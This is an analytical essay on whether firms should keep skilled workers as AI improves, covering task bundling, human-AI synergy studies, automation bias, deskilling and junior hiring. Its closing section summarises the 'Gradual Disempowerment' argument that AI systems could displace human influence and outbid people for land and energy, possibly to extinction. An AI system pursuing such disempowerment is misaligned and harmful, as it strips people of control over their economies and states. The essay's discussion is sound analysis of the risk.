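The same essay illustrates joining the parts with a building site where the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The contract gives a completion date but doesn't mention the wall. Ford's veteran engineers do some of this kind of work in their weekly design reviews.

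AI may still be able to handle integration. An agent with access to the company's files and correspondence might learn what customers usually mean and how to handle exceptions, most of which have happened before. Firms can also get rid of integration tasks without automating them. A bank that offers car loans on only one set of terms has fewer exceptions to handle, although some borrowers will have to go elsewhere.

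### Gradual gains and a sudden end

The O-ring argument implies that steady improvement in AI can abruptly end the employment of the person who does the last few tasks. Suppose the product in the ten-task example sells for $100 at full quality, the person costs $20 per product, and AI costs almost nothing. When AI's quality on the two difficult tasks is 0.70, her work adds about $46 to each product. At 0.87 it still adds more than $21, so the firm keeps her. At 0.89 it adds only about $18, which is less than she costs, so the firm does better without her.

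If AI's quality on those two tasks reaches 0.99, AI alone produces 0.90, while a person who does them at 0.98 lowers the result to 0.89. Keeping her would still be better only if concentrating on those tasks raised her quality above AI's. The O-ring argument therefore can't support an objection in principle to full automation, because the same multiplication can favor keeping her or removing her, depending on whose quality is higher.

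Employers' incentives make the end even more abrupt. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only a person can do, the firm spends the $10 million and still needs the worker. Once only one such task is left, spending that amount saves the firm her whole wage. One reader of the essay concluded that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Gans is less definite about pay in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. As full automation becomes credible, the worker may contribute more than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative to employing her.

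Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants score higher on most measures of exposure. Long-haul driving is mainly one task, and other people do the loading and logistics. But this comparison depends on how one counts a job's tasks. A driver also deals with breakdowns, roadside inspections and customers who aren't there to receive the goods, and a firm that automated only the driving would soon find that someone still had to do this work.

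An occupation could disappear gradually even if individual firms eliminate the role suddenly. Firms pay different wages and lose different amounts when work goes wrong, so they would replace their workers in different years.

### How well the evidence fits

Accountants fit the theory quite well. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers would automate accounting and auditing at 94%. According to Silicon Continent, the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors a decade later, and official projections show their number growing by 5% by 2034. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who spend more of their time recording transactions, is projected to fall by 6%. Interdependent tasks may explain the difference, but so may the fact that accountants sign audits and carry legal liability for them.

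In a broader test with less encouraging results, Ledingham and colleagues had eight AI models estimate how much of each of 2.7 million tasks current AI could perform (the task's "exposure"). The tasks came from 283,484 Civil Service job advertisements. Almost two-thirds of the variation in exposure was between tasks within the same role, so a typical role mixed work that AI could do with work that it couldn't. Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher advertised about 10% fewer posts in the second year after ChatGPT's release.

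If tasks that resist automation protect people's jobs, occupations with a mixture of high and low exposure should have held up better than evenly exposed ones with the same average exposure. The estimates were consistent with this, but the effect was not statistically significant in the main analyses. Ledingham and colleagues measured what AI could do, not whether departments used it, and job advertisements probably omit many integration tasks. A government department also has little reason to hire more people when its work becomes cheaper. Even so, the result only weakly supports a theory that people often cite with confidence.

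### Where the argument fails

The O-ring argument assumes that tasks have to stay together. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate one task from the rest. When separation is easy, the bundle is weak and AI can take over the task. Customers could search for flights and buy tickets without a travel agent's other services, and employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved to complicated and expensive trips. Their remaining work became more valuable, as the theory implies, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

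Tasks that are hard to separate don't always stay with people either. Demirer and colleagues consider a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and writes a report. She may be better than AI at the analysis. But if she does the analysis and AI does the other two steps, she has to check the data it fetched and then hand her results back. If AI does all three steps, she checks only the report. When AI is reliable enough at the analysis, the firm gains more from the reduced checking than from her better analysis, so it gives the analysis to AI.

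Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use AI. Tasks that AI performs sit next to one another in a workflow more often than expected by chance, and AI is more likely to perform a task when it also performs the neighbouring ones. A language model inferred the order of tasks for one of their two datasets, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. This is not full automation, because a person still checks the end of each chain, but people can lose a task to AI even if they are better at it.

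The argument is weakest where mistakes are easy to find and correct. Kremer recognized this and described a version of his model in which workers discard a defective item before anyone wastes more effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. In *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, Collins discusses a variant by the economist Garett Jones, who adds to Kremer's economy a "foolproof" sector in which the O-ring logic does not hold. Fruit picking is probably close to foolproof, since a careless picker bruises some apples without harming the rest of the harvest.

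Software can often retry a failed task. If AI succeeds at a difficult task 70% of the time, and a reliable test catches every failure, three attempts give it a 97% chance of at least one success. With three attempts at each of the two difficult tasks, the AI system in the ten-task example scores 0.87 on its own, which beats the person's 0.82. These figures hold only if the failures are independent, but a system that misunderstands a brief will probably misunderstand it again. They also depend on a reliable test, which programmers often have because they can run the code and see whether it does what it should. The Center for AI Safety's lenient AI judge would have accepted many of the failures as successes. For a bridge, the decisive test may come years after the work is finished, when a second attempt is no longer possible.

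## When does a skilled person improve on what AI does alone?

Employers usually have a person check AI's work when no automatic test can tell good work from bad. But experiments show that, on average, a skilled person and a capable AI together do no better than the better of the two would alone. A skilled person does improve on AI under some conditions, and these are specific enough for an employer to test.

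### Augmentation without synergy

The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 on a scale called Hedges' g. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, the person and the AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). On average, then, the combination did not achieve synergy, the researchers' term for doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

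Hedges' g measures the gap between two groups in units of how much scores vary within the groups:

g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for small experiments' tendency to overstate differences. Suppose loan officers working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 means officers with AI average about 75. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average officer with AI does better than about 70% of officers without it. The common unit lets researchers pool essay grades with completion times, but it also treats a gain in speed as equivalent to a gain in accuracy.

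Synergy is the relevant standard for deciding whether to keep a person in a role. If a bank officer judges 75% of applications correctly alone and 85% with AI, the AI has helped her a great deal. But if the AI judges 90% correctly by itself, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her.

The averages cover widely varying results. For synergy, an estimated 93.8% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than from chance (a statistic called I²), so the average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular job. Unusual results also account for part of that average, which shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments (out of 54) that fitted the statistical model worst.

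There are other reasons for caution. Experimenters who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. Picking the better of the two after seeing the results also favors whichever got lucky, which makes the standard slightly too strict. The estimate of 0.53 could be too high, because the benefits were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. AI agents also did nearly all of the meta-analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. Vaccaro and her co-authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

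The same three researchers had found much the same pattern in an earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

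### Who was better to begin with

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together did better than either alone when the person was stronger alone (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

One team of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that people improved on the AI's accuracy in one and reduced it in the other. In identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, while together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, while together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

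Part of the pattern can be explained by the fact that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations. Someone who ignores the AI completely will score what she would have scored alone, which counts as a large loss if the AI was stronger and no loss if she was. The positive result for stronger people is more informative, because they could not have achieved it by ignoring the AI.

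A person who is weaker than the AI can sometimes improve on its results too. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people knew only slightly more than a third of the answers. Yet teams of people and AI systems got 81.7% right, while the best AI on each team got about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both of the answers the AIs gave, so people contributed mostly by choosing well between them.

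Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback it tended to be positive (g = 0.30), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, that is a problem for the bank, whose officers wait years to find out which loans go bad.

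### The arithmetic of reviewing

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many errors she corrects and how many correct answers she spoils. Suppose AI gets a share *a* of cases right, and a reviewer looks at every answer. She corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *o* of the right ones. The share of final answers that are right is

a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

AI alone scores *a*, so the reviewer helps only if

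(1 − a) × c > a × o

Equivalently, AI's accuracy has to be below c / (c + o). The table shows what happens to 100 loan applications if she corrects 40% of errors and overturns 6% of correct decisions.

| Correct decisions by AI alone | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she overturns | Correct decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 77.8 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 83.2 |
| 87 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 87.0 |
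| 90 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 88.6 |
| 95 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 91.3 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. She raises the accuracy of an AI system that is right 70% of the time by nearly eight percentage points, but she lowers the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time by 1.4 points, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct decisions for her to overturn by mistake. To improve on an AI system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 250 of its correct decisions.

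The rates in the table are invented, but real ones can be less favourable. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right 66.7% of the time. Participants overrode 35.1% of its wrong recommendations and 18.4% of its correct ones. The formula gives a final accuracy of 66.1%, which is what the experimenters observed. People with those rates improve on the AI only if it is right less than about 66% of the time.

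People also have to act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI system that rates videos of teaching. They flagged 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct outputs, but they rarely changed their own ratings. If they had corrected every error they flagged and introduced an error into every correct output they flagged, they would have improved any system that was right less than about 81% of the time. They flagged 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors.

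Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. At an AI accuracy of 90%, the reviewer in the table corrects 4 wrong decisions per 100 and overturns 5.4 correct ones. Suppose the errors she corrects are fraudulent applications that would have cost the bank $50,000 each, and the correct decisions she overturns are good loans worth $3,000 each. She then saves the bank $200,000 and loses it about $16,000, so it should keep her even though she makes its decisions less accurate. This calculation leaves out any harm to the families she wrongly refuses. If the errors she corrects would have cost the bank little and the good loans she refuses are worth a lot, the bank should not keep her.

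### Automation bias and its opposite

Seeing AI's answer changes what a reviewer does, so we can't infer from her skill at doing the work herself how many of AI's errors she will catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

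Wrong suggestions about mammograms reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience made little difference until the advice was bad, when the very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions didn't come from a real product, and radiologists might behave differently with patients at stake.

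The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

People may also catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, so the lower rows of the table above may be too optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare faults, so checking can become more expensive when output is very accurate. Boredom or misplaced trust could also make people miss more errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a good AI system assessed résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

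Redesigning the display may not be enough to make people more accurate when they check an AI's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. The participants missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

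People sometimes trust AI too much, but they also reject its good advice and replace correct answers with wrong ones. In a trial that Margondai and colleagues summarize, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how often people rejected correct AI advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, using ten datasets on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, the person switched in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, the person kept it in 80% of cases. The first situation was more common (21% of all cases, against 13%), so for every 100 cases people rejected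 about 14 correct AI answers and avoided about 10 AI errors. On these rounded figures, a person taking advice from the AI would be right about 73% or 74% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

Berger, Analytis and their co-authors tested an arrangement in which the AI gives no advice. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This beat the usual arrangement by about 4.5 percentage points, and it helped even the strongest third of people, by about two points. But between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person. By the same arithmetic, the result is about 77%, so on average two people and an AI would do roughly as well as the AI alone. In some datasets they did better.

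### A model that predicted its own assumptions

Some errors are hard to catch because the finished work looks good. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use an AI agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task the firm had used in hiring data scientists. The instructions mentioned that the data did not record who had left.

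The participants therefore needed a stand-in for leaving. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it built one from variables in the data and then used the same variables to predict it. Data scientists call this label leakage. For example, someone might label employees "likely to leave" if they attend few meetings and send little email, and then train a model to predict that label from meetings and email. The model will look extremely accurate because it only has to recover the rule behind the label, but it will be no use for predicting who will leave.

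Of the 20 notebooks (documents that combine code with its results), 15 contained a trained model and so could have had this fault. Eleven of them did, and none of the 11 people who submitted those notebooks noticed it.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices by their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. The experts more often explored the data first, broke the work into steps and questioned the agent's choices. The novices more often pasted in the instructions, let the agent run and skimmed the result. One senior designer sent only two prompts, the second asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he couldn't answer any of the questions about how his model worked.

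Skilled participants benefited from their expertise only when they applied it, which took time. Experts scored 51% on average for understanding their own work, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. Only two participants recognized or deliberately avoided the leakage, and both were expert data scientists. One of them understood everything the researchers asked about but had finished only an eighth of the required notebook when time ran out. Participants who understood their work well had completed 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the others.

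The study had only 20 participants, so it can show how a failure happens but not how often. Leakage affected four of the six experts who trained a model and seven of the nine novices who did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose a task that would produce this fault, and they allowed half an hour for work that job applicants had been given days to do. They didn't test anyone on the main task without AI, so the study measures neither augmentation nor synergy. A newer agent might not make the mistake.

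The study casts doubt on whether employing an expert guarantees expert review. It also suggests that automation bias is only part of the problem. In a separate exercise without AI, participants looked for flaws in a finished analysis, and none noticed that its text misdescribed correlations that were practically zero. Finding that flaw required comparing the text with the numbers, which is slow even for people who know how to do it.

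### Do strong or weak workers gain more?

In several experiments, AI helped weaker workers most. According to the overview by Margondai and colleagues, the productivity of inexperienced customer-support agents rose by roughly 30% or more, weaker writers improved more than good ones, and junior software developers gained more than senior ones. If AI closes the gap between novices and experts, employers may have less reason to pay for a skilled worker, even where they still need a person.

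A five-month field experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small business owners, some of whom were randomly chosen to get a GPT-4 business assistant. The final version of the paper found no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by more than 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well.

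The two groups seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. This may be why the Kenyan result differs from the one for customer support. A support agent can often send a suggested reply with little or no editing, while a shop owner has to know which of several sensible-sounding suggestions suits her shop.

AI can also mislead capable people when a task is slightly too hard for it. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which management consultants completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster with AI. On a task chosen to be just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. In another trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers'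 misjudgment is a reason not to rely on employees' impressions of how much AI helps them.

All these experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't. They can help an employer decide who should have AI, but they can't show whether the employer needs the person.

### When accuracy is a reason to keep the person

The strongest case for keeping a skilled person is that she does the work better than AI or knows something that AI does not. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a computer-generated risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know which scores were wrong, so they must have used other information, perhaps what the caller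 had told them. Ford's veteran engineers had a similar advantage over systems whose training data left out much of what the engineers knew.

Even if AI is better overall, a skilled person can still help by reviewing only the cases where it is weak. Suppose AI is right in 97% of 80 routine loan applications and 62% of 20 unusual ones, or 90% overall. The reviewer from the table lowers overall accuracy to 88.6% if she checks every application. If she checks only the 20 unusual ones, she raises it to about 92.3% and reads a fifth as many files.

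It is hard to know which cases to give a skilled person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried passing questions to people when an AI model's confidence in its answer was low. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect sorting could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The actual gain was much smaller because the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. The model, GPT-5-mini, was a small one from 2025. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and specialists might have known more of the answers that the model got wrong.

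Giving the person some of the tasks looks more promising than having her check everything. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, including for synergy, when people and AI divided the work. They warn that other features of those experiments could explain the result, but it fits the earlier argument that a person adds most by doing the few bottleneck tasks that AI does badly.

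A bank that wants to keep its loan officers because they make lending more accurate can test whether they do. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work that people review and measuring how many they find. The bank would also need to include decisions it knows are correct, count how many the officers overturn, and assign a cost to each kind of mistake. If the errors the officers correct would have cost more than the errors they introduce, by enough to cover their salaries, the bank should keep them. Otherwise, they make the lending worse or too expensive, and a customer who still wants a person to decide needs a reason other than accuracy.

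The bank would have to repeat the test each time it changed its AI system. Officers who pass with a system that is right 80% of the time could fail with its successor, even if they had lost no skill from practicing less.

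## What is put at risk when nobody can do the job without AI?

An AI system that normally does a job better than people could still leave them worse off if it fails after they have lost the ability to do the job themselves. Studies disagree about how easily individual workers lose their skills. The risk to whole trades is probably greater, because a trade that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts. A more speculative argument is that people will lose influence over governments and markets once neither needs their labour.

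### Bainbridge's operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to, and the operator gets whatever is left, usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. He has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual despite having less of it. He may be unable to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings.

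Knowledge also fades without use, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the state of the process, which nobody can do before an emergency.

Problems can take a generation to appear. The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the plants depended on skills that later operators would not have. A firm could automate a role, see nothing go wrong for fifteen years, and wrongly conclude that automating it was safe.

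This objection concerns the performance of the whole arrangement over many years, including its worst days. It would no longer apply if AI never failed in ways that mattered, or if a second, independent system could take over from the first. AI agents can also handle many unusual cases that a plant controller in 1983 could not, so they may need human help less often.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

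Deskilling is the loss of a skill, in a person or a profession, because a machine now does the work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians who use AI, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctor has a high adenoma detection rate.

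Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies performed without it, in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At that rate, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients.

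The study was not a randomized trial, and it covered only a few months in one country. Detection rates can vary with the season, and the patients whom doctors examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test but is less well validated than adenoma detection. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterward. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that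 rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors, three of whom did only a few procedures in the last phase.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

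### Learning to program with an assistant

Beginners have little skill to lose, but AI might stop them from acquiring any. In an experiment at Anthropic for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

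The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. They were not significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed by anyone who checks AI's code for an employer. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned this skill by fixing them.

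Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
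| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The instruction to work as fast as possible may also have encouraged shortcuts. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is an old model, but Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people have to think less about what to ask them. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

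*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The second finding is only a correlation, because participants chose whether to ask.

### When a firm has no fallback

When a firm's AI stops working or becomes unavailable, the firm needs the skills its staff have lost. This can happen for reasons unrelated to the AI's quality, as when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety could wait to finish its tests, but a bank whose AI agents handled every mortgage would have to switch to another supplier's model, find people who could do the work, or stop lending.

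Stopping work is sometimes acceptable. Bainbridge pointed out that when shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do that, and it doesn't matter whether the operator could have saved the situation. A bank could probably turn away new mortgage applications for a week, but it could not turn away a family that had to pay for its house on Friday.

An employer can find people to do the job as long as other employers still have them. Ford recruited some of its veteran engineers from suppliers, and would have had fewer to choose from if the suppliers had automated the same work. A bank can reasonably plan to hire officers from its competitors in an emergency, but not if all the banks are planning to do the same.

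### Many firms with one model

Banks that use the same model are also likely to have emergencies on the same day. Reliance on one algorithm across many firms is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if all the farmers have planted the same variety. It is the subject of Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021).

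Suppose the systems of ten banks each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, customers usually lose one bank at a time and can go to another. If all ten banks depend on one supplier, the total number of failures is the same, but all ten fail on the same days.

Shared mistakes about individuals work in much the same way. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If the mistakes are independent, an applicant who tries all three has a chance of

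0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000, of wrongful refusal everywhere. If the banks use the same model with the same data, the chance is one in ten. Each bank is exactly as accurate as before, so a test at any one of them would miss the problem. The real difference is probably smaller, because loan officers share rules and prejudices too, and banks can give the same model different instructions. A shared model also has one advantage, which is that its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once.

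The overall harm from monoculture is unclear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss of total welfare that monoculture could cause in a simplified hiring market, and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. But total welfare can stay high even if every employer rejects the same few applicants, which is the concern of *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). A result about hiring also provides little evidence about a failure that stops every bank at once.

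### Where will the next experts come from?

Employers mostly train beginners by paying them to do simple work. Suppose a junior loan officer costs a bank $60,000 a year and does simple work worth $50,000, so training her costs $10,000. If AI can do the simple work for almost nothing, training her costs nearly the full $60,000. Because a competitor can hire her once she is trained, each bank would rather another bank did the training.

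*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls the equivalent danger in software the skill pipeline problem. Firms hire fewer junior developers, and those they hire learn less because AI does much of the work. Yet demand for senior developers remains high.

Employment of young people has already weakened in the occupations where AI could do most of the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month and divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 is 19% less than 1.10), up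 from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

Firms might have cut junior hiring even without AI, because of remote work. Many of the jobs that AI could do are computer jobs that people can also do from home, where beginners may be harder to train. Google economists blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, while allowing for other differences between them. They took their remote-work figures from Lambert and Schindler.

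| Differences between occupations allowed for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

On these figures, remote work explains a little of the gap and interest rates almost none of it. Education accounts for about half, and the 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance. AI could still be a cause, because it may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach and so may have its effect in occupations with many graduates. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks outright instead of using it for help, and remote work and interest rates would not explain that pattern.

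Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

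A shortage of experts would take much longer to appear. A 24-year-old whom no bank hires in 2026 might have become a senior loan officer by 2041. Unless AI can do the senior work by then, banks will be short of people who take fifteen years to train. They could protect themselves by treating training as a cost of business and teaching beginners in other ways. For software, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* recommends a solid grounding in coding and practice in specifying exactly what a program should do and checking that it does.

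### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden failure or rebellion by AI. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's labour and thinking. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms prosper mostly by employing people to make what other people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even self-interested rulers have had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights.

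If AI did this work, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less to fear from unhappy citizens. Workers on strike would have no leverage, and consumers without wages would have little influence over what firms produced. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that kept its people while competitors used cheaper AI would lose business. Firms that grew rich from AI could also lobby against laws that might slow the change.

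In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer direct the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could plausibly end in human extinction.

This objection becomes stronger as AI improves, so, like an objection of principle, better AI does not remove it. But it concerns human labour as a whole, so it gives no reason to keep a person in any particular role. One bank's decision about its loan officers, for example, would make no noticeable difference.

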